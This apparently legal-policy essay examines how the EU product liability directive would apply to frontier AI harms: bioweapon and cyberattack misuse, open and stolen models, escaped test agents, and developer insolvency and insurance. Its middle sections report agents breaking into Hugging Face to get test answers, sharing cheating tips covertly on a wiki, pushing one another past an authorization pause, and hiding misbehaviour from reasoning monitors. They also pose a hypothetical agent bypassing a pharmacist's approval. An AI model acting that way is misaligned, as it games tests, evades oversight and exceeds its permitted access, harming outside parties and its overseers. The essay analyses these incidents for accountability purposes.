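American cases show how judges might decide whether someone else's crime relieves a defendant of liability. In a 2008 case that Ramakrishnan cites, the Florida Supreme Court held that whoever possesses anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. However, American courts have generally refused to hold gun sellers strictly liable for shootings, reasoning that the danger lies in misusing a gun, not in selling it. A chatbot has many more peaceful uses than anthrax, but its safeguards against biological weapons exist only because someone might attempt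 a biological attack, so it would be strange if such an attack excused their failure.

### A cyberattack on a hospital

Attacks on computer systems are a more immediate concern. In a case reported in December 2026, a hacker used about $5,000 worth of commercial AI services to break into more than 100 company websites, or about $50 per break-in, according to *AI黑客攻击成本仅50美元 企业损失到底谁来赔* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Models can also find the weaknesses such attacks require. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that one of its new models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

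Suppose a hacker uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network through a flaw in its patient records software. Doctors lose access to scans, which delays treatment, and several patients die. Their families could sue both the company that made the records software and the model's developer.

The claim against the records company fits recital 55 closely. The law firm Reed Smith advises that a company may be strictly liable if an attacker exploits a flaw the company could have repaired and someone is injured. If the records company had supplied an update that the hospital never installed, it could probably avoid liability for the missing repair. The hospital's failure would not reduce the families' claim against another liable company, because a court can reduce it only for the fault of the injured people or of those for whom they are responsible, and patients are not responsible for the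 hospital's computers.

The claim against the AI developer raises the same issues as the pathogen case, but it is harder to decide what the model should have refused, because a hospital's own security staff may ask the same questions as criminals in order to find flaws before they do. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts can draw a clear line between the ability to attack and the ability to find weaknesses in code. InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that the AI search company Perplexity used AI-based security tools to repel an autonomous AI attacker.

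The same article reports that, at a conference in New York, the head of the food company Kraft Heinz wanted AI developers to take more responsibility for such attacks, while a Google representative compared developers to computer manufacturers whose machines criminals use. The comparison works for a model that writes ordinary code but is weaker for one that carries out a break-in step by step, because AI developers try to make their models refuse criminal requests, and computer manufacturers do not usually build their machines to do that.

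The low cost of AI attacks could help the families prove causation. If the same hacker could have broken into only two of the 100 sites without the model, each victim could estimate a 98% chance that the hacker needed the model to break into their site. But skilled criminals attacked hospitals long before they had AI, so a court would need to know whether the attacker was skilled enough to succeed without it.

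The families also have to prove that the attack killed their relatives. Suppose a stroke patient normally has a 30% risk of dying and the delay raises it to 50%. If he dies, there is a 40% probability that the delay caused his death. If there is also a 60% probability that the model's defect made the break-in possible, the probability that the defect caused his death is only 24%. Across many hospitals the attack would clearly have killed people, yet each family might fail to prove its own case. Compensation for a lost chance suits this problem well. French courts could award part of the damages for the patient's reduced chance of recovery.

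Frequent attacks would gradually make later claims easier, because courts could use a few earlier judgments about similar break-ins to decide what damage is typical of a given defect.

### Models that people download, modify or steal

If the attacker had downloaded the model and run it on his own computer, the families might have no claim, because Article 2(2) exempts non-commercial open-source software. The exemption would normally cover a model that a university publishes for research.

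A frontier developer that gives a model away may not qualify for the European exemption for free and open-source software. Under recital 26, free supply can still be commercial, for example as part of a sponsoring campaign, and a company might give a model away to attract customers to its paid services. Ramakrishnan considers it arguable that American product liability would apply to such a release. heise's *Software providers beware* describes the scope of the European exemption as still under discussion. Recital 14 refers to licences that allow anyone to run, copy, change and distribute the software, so a model whose licence prohibits certain uses may also fall outside the exemption.

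Even without the exemption, open release makes it harder to prove who was responsible. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record what users ask, and a court can order it to disclose the records. No such records exist for a downloaded model unless the attacker keeps them. Ramakrishnan concludes that the need to prove causation rewards developers for choosing the riskier form of release. Under a fault-based rule, a court can at least offset this by treating a reckless release as careless, which it cannot do under pure strict liability. The directive could have a similar effect if courts decided that a dangerous model is defective when anyone can remove its safeguards.

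Many women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, could not identify the manufacturer. American courts let them claim from several manufacturers according to each one's share of the market. The directive has no such rule for families who cannot tell which open model an attacker used.

Under Article 8(2), a company that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and sells the result counts as a manufacturer, so it could be liable for harm caused by removing the safeguards. Wagner points out that the rule applies only to commercial activity and excludes, for example, someone who converts a pickup truck into a sports car as a hobby and then sells it. It would also exclude an attacker who modifies a model for his own use and a hobbyist who posts an "uncensored" version for free.

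The original developer remains liable for defects that were there from the start. It would argue that its model was safe until someone else changed it, and the families would reply that safeguards that are easy to remove were never adequate. A company that sold the modified version would have a defence if it could prove that the defect was in a part it had not changed. It might claim that it had removed only the refusals and that the dangerous knowledge was already in the model.

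The directive's definitions could also keep liability with the original developer. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee it in its initial risk assessment. Article 8(2) might therefore not apply if the developer had predicted that its safeguards would be removed. Wagner's broader reading would avoid this odd result, because he counts any change that affects the safety of at least part of a product as substantial.

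A modification also remains within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised it, and an open-source licence authorises everyone to make modifications. A developer could forbid removing the safeguards, but its model might then no longer count as open-source software.

Other EU rules do not settle the matter. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the EU's general guide to product rules has a three-part test for software changes, but the test was not designed for systems whose behaviour changes continuously. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds it unclear how much someone must change a general-purpose model before it becomes a new model under the AI Act.

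Theft creates a different gap in EU product liability. If a spy steals an unreleased model and uses it in an attack, the developer can defend itself by proving that it never placed the model on the market. Ramakrishnan identifies the same gap in American product liability and relies on fault-based law to fill it. European victims would probably have to rely on fault-based law too.

A claim can also fail because of where the model was supplied. Wagner notes that the directive does not cover products sold elsewhere that buyers then bring into the EU. If the attacker planned everything abroad with a model that nobody had supplied on the EU market, the victims' families would have no claim under the directive, even if the victims died in Europe.

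Legal scholars disagree about whether open models deserve special treatment. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares such treatment to the discredited idea that charities should be immune from lawsuits. Choi argues that giving software away may be generous and useful but does not remove the usual reasons to require care. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also opposes an exemption based on openness. But AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that proposals to restrict open models, or to make developers liable for other people's misuse and modifications, would discourage the development of open models. Open release also has safety benefits, since independent researchers can download and study the model.

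### Whether developers should be liable for misuse at all

The directive takes a middle position in a mostly American debate. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a legislative proposal, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. It gives the example of a model that helps develop a biological weapon, and compares the risk to that of activities American law already treats as abnormally dangerous. Under this rule, victims' families would not have to prove that the model was defective.

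Ramakrishnan opposes this kind of rule, mainly because a developer would pay for all the harm a model does but receive only part of its benefits. Suppose a biology feature earns the developer €10 million, gives users €40 million in benefits beyond what they pay, and causes €20 million in expected harm through misuse. Society gains €30 million overall, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose €10 million, so it would remove the feature.

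Steven Shavell and Weil have proposed subsidies to correct for such benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help, because the developer would still save money by blocking each risky answer. This objection is weaker against the directive, because the developer pays nothing under it when someone misuses a model that was not defective. But the families of people killed through such misuse would then receive nothing from the developer.

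*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that companies that join its system of private oversight be immune from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. They would still be liable for their own use of models, for example if a model escaped from a company's servers and harmed outsiders.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for catastrophic harm they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supports the bill, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was a markedly weak approach to corporate liability and unlikely to pass. A European government could not give developers the same protection from claims under the directive, because Article 15 prohibits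 national laws that limit or exclude a company's liability to injured people.

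## Harm from models that act against their developer's intentions

Causation is usually simpler to prove when a model causes harm on its own than when someone misuses it, because the victim does not have to show what an attacker could have achieved without the model. It can be harder to establish that the directive applies, because a model can do harm before its developer has supplied it to anyone, as happened in July 2026.

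### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company tried to isolate the tests from the internet but left out many of the safeguards it applies to released models. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of what followed, but GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, also took part.

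Agents running on these models reached the internet and looked for the answers on other companies' systems. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked one other outside service. The known damage was limited. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported soon after the break-in that Hugging Face had found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

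The agents seem to have been trying only to pass the test, but this was still misalignment harm, which does not require malice. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some agents already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days, on the mistaken assumption that the grader would also check how they had found it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that the system had cheated rather than run amok. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considered "rogue" a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended.

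OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents then overloaded an internal service, which OpenAI repaired before resuming the tests on 7 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says that its own security alert on 19 July led it to the agents and that it informed Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says instead that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

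OpenAI then quarantined the research model, delayed its largest training runs and isolated its test environments more strictly. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

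### Similar incidents and the first lawsuits

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Meta disclosed an incident of its own on 5 August. CTV News reported that a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company, had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model then hacked another company. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Google later made a similar disclosure.

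Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted a way to hold developers accountable but planned no legal action at the time (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*). On 29 September, the public interest group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. The group relied on laws against unfair competition and unauthorised computer access, and said that the incident had forced it to divert staff and resources (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

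The group wants a court order against practices that lead to such hacks, but the directive gives injured people only a right to compensation. California passed a law in 2025 to stop defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. The directive does not need such a rule, because courts applying it examine whether the product was defective, not who chose the harmful act.

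### Who could have claimed under the directive

Even if the directive had applied in July 2026, Hugging Face could not have used it, because it is a company. Individual users of its platform would probably have had no claim either, because the agents mainly copied data rather than destroying or corrupting it. If the agents had deleted a student's hobby project, the student could have claimed the cost of restoring it.

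An earlier incident comes closer to harming private individuals. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used a programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, which shared tips for cheating on tests. If a private person ran the wiki as a hobby, she could argue that the agents had corrupted her data. But if she could restore the old pages for free, she would have no material loss to claim. It would also be difficult to get compensation for the hours that she and other volunteers spent deleting messages.

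### Whether an unreleased model is on the market

Even if an injured person brought a claim, OpenAI could argue that it had neither placed the research model on the market nor put it into service, because it had not released the model. The European Parliament and Council directive defines placing on the market as the first supply of a product for distribution, consumption or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply the research model to anyone, so it did not place it on the market.

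Putting into service is broader and means the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has already placed it on the market. Article 4(10)(c) adds that a company can be a manufacturer even if it develops a product only for its own use. A factory that builds a robot for its own assembly line is therefore liable if a defect in the robot injures a visitor. A frontier developer would be in the same position if it let an unreleased model control the doors and lifts of its Dublin office.

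The Hugging Face case is less clear, because the definition requires use "in the Union". A court could look at where the staff started the test, where the model ran, or where the agents did their damage. If it looked at where the damage was done, the directive would cover almost any escaped model that reached a European server. A court would more likely look at where the company ran the model, because a developer that tests a model in California is not using it commercially on someone else's computer in Frankfurt. That would exclude a test on American servers even if the victims were European.

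If the developer ran the same test in a Dublin data centre, the use would be in the EU, and the dispute would be about whether testing a model counts as putting it into service. An injured person could point out that the definition does not require a finished product, a customer or a payment, and that companies test models in order to sell them. The developer could answer that a prototype on a test bench is not yet in service in any ordinary sense, and that this model was never meant for sale. Both readings fit the text, so the Court of Justice would probably have to choose between them.

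The developer has to prove this defence, which helps the victim because only the developer knows where its models run. However, Article 2(1) limits the directive to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so a court might first ask the victim to show that the directive applies.

A developer worried about liability could run its riskiest tests outside the EU. Moving the tests would probably cost much less than making them safe, but it would not protect Europeans, since an agent that reaches the internet can attack a hospital in any country.

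Some of the models in these incidents were also commercial products, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's model, which Shepparton News identifies as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta promotes that model for real-world coding. An injured person could argue that the developer had already placed the same model on the market. The developer would reply that it had supplied customers with a different product, just as a carmaker that sells cars has not supplied its test prototype. OpenAI has evidence for such a reply. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If a court accepted the distinction, the directive would not cover the test version, even though customers were using the same underlying network.

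### A released agent in a hospital

The result changes if the agent is on sale and a person dies. Suppose a developer releases an agent in March 2027, and a hospital in Lyon uses it to prepare medication orders. That December, the agent cannot finish a task because a pharmacist has not approved an order. It bypasses the approval step and sends the order twice, and the patient dies of an overdose.

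OpenAI found similar behavior in its tests, where agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks and some tried increasingly risky methods. But the family is in a much better position than Hugging Face, because the directive covers death and the developer supplied the agent in the EU. The family also does not need to prove what anyone at the company knew or intended. By contrast, Tucker reports that American prosecutors would struggle to show that a developer "knowingly" or "intentionally" entered a network that its agents had attacked unprompted.

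As with the hospital cyberattack, poor supervision by the hospital would not reduce what the developer owes. If the hospital had built the agent for its own use on top of the developer's model, it would also be a manufacturer, and the family could sue both the hospital and the developer.

The developer might argue that the agent was safe in March and developed the harmful behavior later, for instance from notes it kept on earlier shifts, including one about how to finish an order without approval. But a court also considers what a product can learn after release, and the family could argue that the agent was defective from the start because it would act on such a note.

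An agent could also pick up the habit from other agents. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent recognised that running code on the company's systems would be unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it did. A hospital may run agents from several developers, each of which behaves safely alone. A court considers interactions between such agents if they are foreseeable, and a developer would struggle to argue that they were unforeseeable after OpenAI's account of agents adopting goals from one another.

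### Updates and the developer's control

A developer that can still update an agent generally cannot defend itself by showing that a defect arose after release. Article 11(2) extends this rule to defects caused by a lack of updates needed for safety. The table shows how the rule applies to different versions of the hospital case.

| What happened after March | Can the developer say the defect came later? |
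|---|---|
| A June update made the agent more persistent | No, because the developer supplied the update |
| The agent learned from its own notes | Probably not, if it still ran on the developer's servers |
| Other customers reported skipped approvals in August, and no fix followed | No, if a fix was necessary to keep the agent safe |
| The hospital ran its own copy and refused a fix in October | Perhaps, if the fix would have prevented the death |

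Article 11(2) makes the developer bear the cost of an injury that a missing safety update would have prevented, without requiring anyone to supply updates. A developer can therefore stop supporting an old agent, but it remains exposed to liability as long as hospitals use the agent and the developer could still repair it. Switching off a hosted agent may be the cheapest way to end that exposure.

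Misalignment is harder to repair than an ordinary programming error. A developer may know that its agent skips approvals without knowing how to train it to stop, and new training could create a different fault. But an update could leave the model unchanged and instead remove the agent's permission to send orders, or add a separate program that blocks any order without a pharmacist's approval. The large effect of ChatGPT's surrounding software in OpenAI's tests suggests that such measures can work. A developer would therefore struggle to persuade a court that no useful update was possible.

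If the hospital chose to stay on an older version that the developer still hosted, the developer would remain in control and could have withdrawn that version. Customers often want a stable version because a sudden change could disrupt their work, but the directive gives developers a reason to restrict access to an old version that has a dangerous fault.

### Whether a developer can call misalignment undiscoverable

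Even if the defect existed in March, the developer can invoke the development-risk defence by arguing that nobody could have discovered it.

The disclosures of 2026 weaken this defence for every model the directive covers, because all those models will reach the market later. By August, OpenAI had published four patterns behind the Hugging Face incident: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It also pointed to a decade-old example in which a game-playing agent kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. An agent that skips an approval to complete its work closely fits the first two patterns.

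The developer could reply that knowing some agents cheat does not mean it could find this fault in this agent, which is a reasonable argument when a failure is rare. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), or about one in every 47,000 runs. At that rate, a developer that checks 1,000 runs has a 2% chance of seeing at least one failure, while one that checks 141,000 has a 95% chance. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, it will fail about 21 times daily.

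However, the defence does not depend on how much testing the developer chose to pay for. If known methods would have revealed the fault in a larger test, the developer should lose. It should also lose if records from customers' use revealed the fault before the patient died, because it still controlled the agent after release. OpenAI concluded that the monitoring system it had in place by August would have caught the July activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before the incident, it already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI called the break-in unprecedented, but that would not be enough to show that nobody could have discovered the danger.

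California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations, and they concern the company's conduct rather than a defect in a product. If they are correct, they would make it very difficult for OpenAI to argue that no one could have known a released agent might fail in a similar way.

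The defence would be more useful to a developer if tests had not revealed the failure. Some agents in the ExploitGym runs reasoned about how the grader worked, and a model that could recognise a test might behave well until its release. Developers rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning to notice this, but Nolan reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of its newer Astra model reveals substantially less about misbehaviour. If no known method could expose a hidden tendency, the developer might prove that nobody could have discovered it. The directive would then give the least protection against misalignment that testing cannot catch before release.

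The family's best answer would be to argue instead that the product was defective because it let an agent send medication orders without a check that the agent could not bypass. Anyone could have discovered that weakness by looking at the design. If courts accept this argument, developers will have a reason to limit what their agents can do whenever they cannot verify how the agents will behave. If courts focus on the model's hidden tendency, a developer may benefit from the limits of current science.

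### Whether developers would look for failures and publish them

A developer that finds a failure in its own model can no longer use the defence that nobody could have discovered it, even if it keeps the finding secret. If it publishes the finding, it loses little more under this defence, and its competitors lose the defence too because the knowledge is now accessible. A competitor that ignores published research takes a large legal risk, so in this respect the directive encourages developers to learn from one another's failures.

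A public account of an agent skipping approvals in a test would also help the Lyon family show that their claim is plausible, and it could attract regulators and lawsuits outside the directive. Since a failure confined to testing will rarely give anyone a claim under the directive, a developer may prefer to fix it quietly. That would still protect its own customers, but other developers would not learn what to look for.

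In 2026, Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's disclosure and encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. But OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. When OpenAI invited researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident, it set the terms and limited their review to roughly the week of the breach. Outsiders therefore depend partly on developers for information about such failures.

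On balance, the directive gives developers a reason to find faults before release if those faults could later injure someone and the developers can repair them. It gives them much less reason to study or publish failures that they expect to stay inside the laboratory. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents could fill part of this gap, and the European Commission has confirmed that it received a report from OpenAI about the wiki.

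### Which stages of development the directive covers

The next table assumes that a defective model kills someone in the EU and that the family can prove its case.

| Stage | Status of the model | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing outside the EU | Probably neither on the market nor in service | Probably none |
| Testing on servers in the EU | Disputed | Possible |
| Ordinary internal work at an EU office | In service | Yes |
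| Free trial for a few European businesses | On the market | Yes |
| General release in the EU | On the market | Yes |

Misalignment creates liability mainly when a released agent kills or injures someone, or destroys private property or data. An agent that gives a hospital patient an overdose meets these conditions, but one that breaks into a company's systems and only copies its files does not.

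The gap matters most for severe harm. Developers test their most capable models before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off, and the Hugging Face incident showed that such a model can reach outside systems. If one escaped from an American laboratory and disabled hospital networks across Europe, patients could die and their families would have no claim under the directive. They would have to bring fault-based claims under national law, unless the EU adopted a rule like Van Sparrentak's proposal to make developers liable for testing as well. However large the loss, the directive would not increase the developer's expected liability, so it would give the developer no added reason to make the test safer.

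## Losses larger than a developer or its insurers can pay

Families who win their case still need the developer to have the money. A large developer can easily pay for one death or a hundred, but compensation for a disaster with enough victims could exceed everything the developer and its insurers have.

### The limit that the 1985 directive allowed

The 1985 directive let member states limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The limit had to be at least 70 million ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro. Only a few countries used this option, among them Germany, Spain and Portugal. Germany set its limit at €85 million, and if total claims exceeded the limit, German law reduced each claim proportionally.

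Such a limit protected producers only when one defect hurt many people, which is how a weakness in a frontier model would do severe harm. Suppose 2,000 of the people killed in the pathogen attack lived in Germany and their families' claims averaged €300,000 per death. The claims would total €600 million, but under the old limit the families would receive €85 million, or €42,500 per death. If twice as many had died, the developer would still owe €85 million.

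Article 15 of the new EU directive forbids any limit, in national law or in a contract, on what a company owes an injured person. This change matters only for large disasters, unlike most of the other changes. The old limits still apply to models that reached the market before 9 December 2026, to the extent that the 1985 directive covers software at all.

"No cap" means only that the law sets no maximum. It cannot make a company able to pay.

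### Why assets still set a ceiling

A company can lose no more than it has, so it treats all losses above that amount alike, as Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer has €20 billion at risk and victims are certain to win claims for their full losses. If the chance of a disaster is 0.1%, the developer expects to pay €20 million, whether the disaster would do €50 billion of damage or €500 billion. The table shows how much different safeguards would save.

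| Safeguard | Society's expected saving | Developer's expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of a €50 billion disaster | €25 million | €10 million |
| Halves the chance of a €500 billion disaster | €250 million | €10 million |
| Shrinks a €50 billion disaster to €10 billion | €40 million | €10 million |
| Shrinks a €500 billion disaster to €50 billion | €450 million | Nothing |

The developer still has some reason to make either disaster less likely, but it has no financial reason to reduce the damage from the larger one unless it can bring that damage below €20 billion. This matters for AI because many safeguards work by limiting damage. For example, a developer could build a switch that stops every copy of an agent within seconds, or arrange to warn health authorities as soon as its staff discover that a user has been growing a virus.

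The ceiling also leads developers to spend too little on prevention. In the earlier example, where each extra €10 million of precautions halves the risk, the ideal spending was about €74 million for a €50 billion disaster. For a €500 billion disaster, it would be about €108 million. A developer with €20 billion to lose would spend €61 million in both cases. That would leave the chance of disaster two and a half times as high as under ideal spending for the smaller disaster, and 25 times as high for the larger one.

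Shavell found that a fault rule can keep a company careful even if its assets are somewhat smaller than the harm it might cause, and a defect standard can do the same. If courts required €74 million of precautions against the €50 billion disaster, the developer would comply, because its cheapest alternative would cost about €76 million in precautions and expected damages. But if they required €108 million against the €500 billion disaster, the developer would save €32 million by not complying.

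These calculations assume that a developer considers only its own money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for selling shares to the public, says the company must also balance the interests of people its conduct affects. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they could spend more on safety than other shareholders would like. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company warns investors it may delay or withhold a model that needs more testing, which could hurt its competitive position. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

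### What Anthropic and OpenAI could pay

The €20 billion in these examples is far less than the richest developers have. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), only Google and Berkshire Hathaway, among companies that are not banks, held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. In November, Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its public share offering and another $26.0 billion from seven technology companies, before costs (Anthropic, 2026). These sums total nearly $250 billion, less whatever the company has spent since.

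A developer with $250 billion could pay the claims from a very large disaster, because the directive compensates only part of the loss. In the pathogen attack, victims could claim 12% of the total loss. At that rate, claims would reach $250 billion only if the total loss exceeded $2 trillion. The losses that nobody can claim therefore weaken such a developer's incentive to prevent harm even in disasters far too small to bankrupt it.

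However, victims would have to share the money with other creditors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Suppose a developer with $250 billion went bankrupt owing victims $400 billion, while its suppliers claimed $200 billion for broken contracts. If all these creditors ranked equally, the victims would receive about $167 billion. Lenders with a security interest in particular assets would normally collect from those assets first.

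OpenAI is in a weaker position. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*). Unless investors replace it, that is almost $4 billion a month that victims could no longer collect. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. The Financial Times calculated a quarterly loss of $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million for Anthropic. Most of Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion over nine months came from how the company accounted for convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares.

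EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes that OpenAI more often buys its chips and servers, while Anthropic relies more on rented computers. A court can order the sale of servers that a company owns but not of those it rents, and even owned servers lose value quickly.

A developer running short of money may become less careful. If a risky release succeeds, the owners keep the profits, but if it causes a disaster, they lose a company that might have failed anyway.

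### Why market value is different

Investors value the developers at far more than the cash they hold. Anthropic's share offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, and OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation was $1.25 trillion. Victims cannot simply collect these sums, because the shares belong to investors, who are not personally liable for the company's debts, and the share price reflects expected future profits. Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to over $110 in the week before 1 December, which made its investors richer but gave the company no additional cash.

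A developer's market value can still help compensate victims if the company survives. A developer that owed more than its cash could sell new shares to pay, which would reduce the value of existing investors' holdings. Victims can also become owners. After the asbestos producer Johns-Manville went bankrupt in the 1980s, a trust for its victims received a majority of its shares. The owners of a trillion-dollar developer therefore have much more to lose than the company's cash.

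A developer's value would probably collapse after a disaster. If its model had contributed to 5,000 deaths, customers might leave and governments might restrict its products, leaving much less for victims to collect. Fear of such a collapse gives owners a strong reason to prevent disasters even without the directive. The directive strengthens that reason only by the amount victims could still collect.

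### How insurance changes the incentive

Insurance can raise the maximum that victims collect. If a developer with €20 billion at risk has to buy €50 billion of cover, victims of a €50 billion disaster can be paid in full. If the chance of such a disaster is 0.1% a year, an insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would set the premium at €50 million a year. A safeguard that halved the chance would cut the premium by €25 million a year and reduce society's expected loss by the same amount.

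A developer would not normally buy this policy voluntarily. Without insurance, it expects to lose only €20 million a year, so most of the premium would pay for losses that otherwise fall on the victims. According to Shavell's paper, the same problem applies to judgment-proof companies in general, and those least able to pay for the harm they cause have the least reason to insure against it.

Insurance weakens a developer's incentive to prevent harm if the premium does not depend on safety. Suppose the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones and charges them all €50 million. The safeguard that halves the risk then saves the developer nothing, whereas without insurance it would have saved €10 million. Insurers can reduce this problem by auditing developers, making them pay the first part of any loss, or setting conditions on coverage. An insurer might require outside testing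 before each release, or refuse to cover agents that can send medication orders without a pharmacist's approval.

Insurers have long set such conditions. Boiler insurers began employing inspectors in the nineteenth century, and many cyber insurers now ask whether a company protects its accounts with more than a password. But the American legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers do much less to reduce their customers' risks than people often suppose. An insurer that pays for expensive inspections may lose business to a cheaper competitor, and rivals can copy what it learns.

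Frontier models are also much harder to inspect than boilers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its ability to measure how well its models follow human intentions "may decline", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. If the developer cannot measure this, an outside insurer is unlikely to price it accurately. An insurer cannot rely on a list of safeguards either, because Anthropic admits that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got round them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

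If a developer breaks a condition of its insurance policy and the insurer refuses to pay, the victims may receive nothing from the policy. Compulsory car insurance generally avoids this by making the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from the driver.

### What insurers cover now

Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, had already drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI in several kinds of business policy. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still pay for harm AI causes, which insurers call "silent" cover. The new exclusions are meant to end that uncertainty, so they could leave a developer with less cover.

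Other insurers have begun to sell AI cover. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has offered policies since 2018 that pay if an AI system performs worse than promised. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian firm, began selling liability cover for AI failures through the Lloyd's market in London. These policies mostly protect businesses against ordinary errors, such as a chatbot giving customers the wrong price.

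The largest developers have some insurance, but not much. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would be only a few percent of the €7 billion that victims of the pathogen attack could claim. It would cover a much larger share of the claims in lawsuits over individual suicides.

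One reason for the low limits is that AI failures can affect many customers at the same time. An insurer can pay for a house fire because most of its other customers' houses do not burn down in the same week, but 10,000 businesses using the same faulty model could all make claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of connected losses from a single AI provider's mistake.

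Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. Nolan quotes the company as saying that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. EconoTimes reports that the company also warned that insurers may lack the expertise. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

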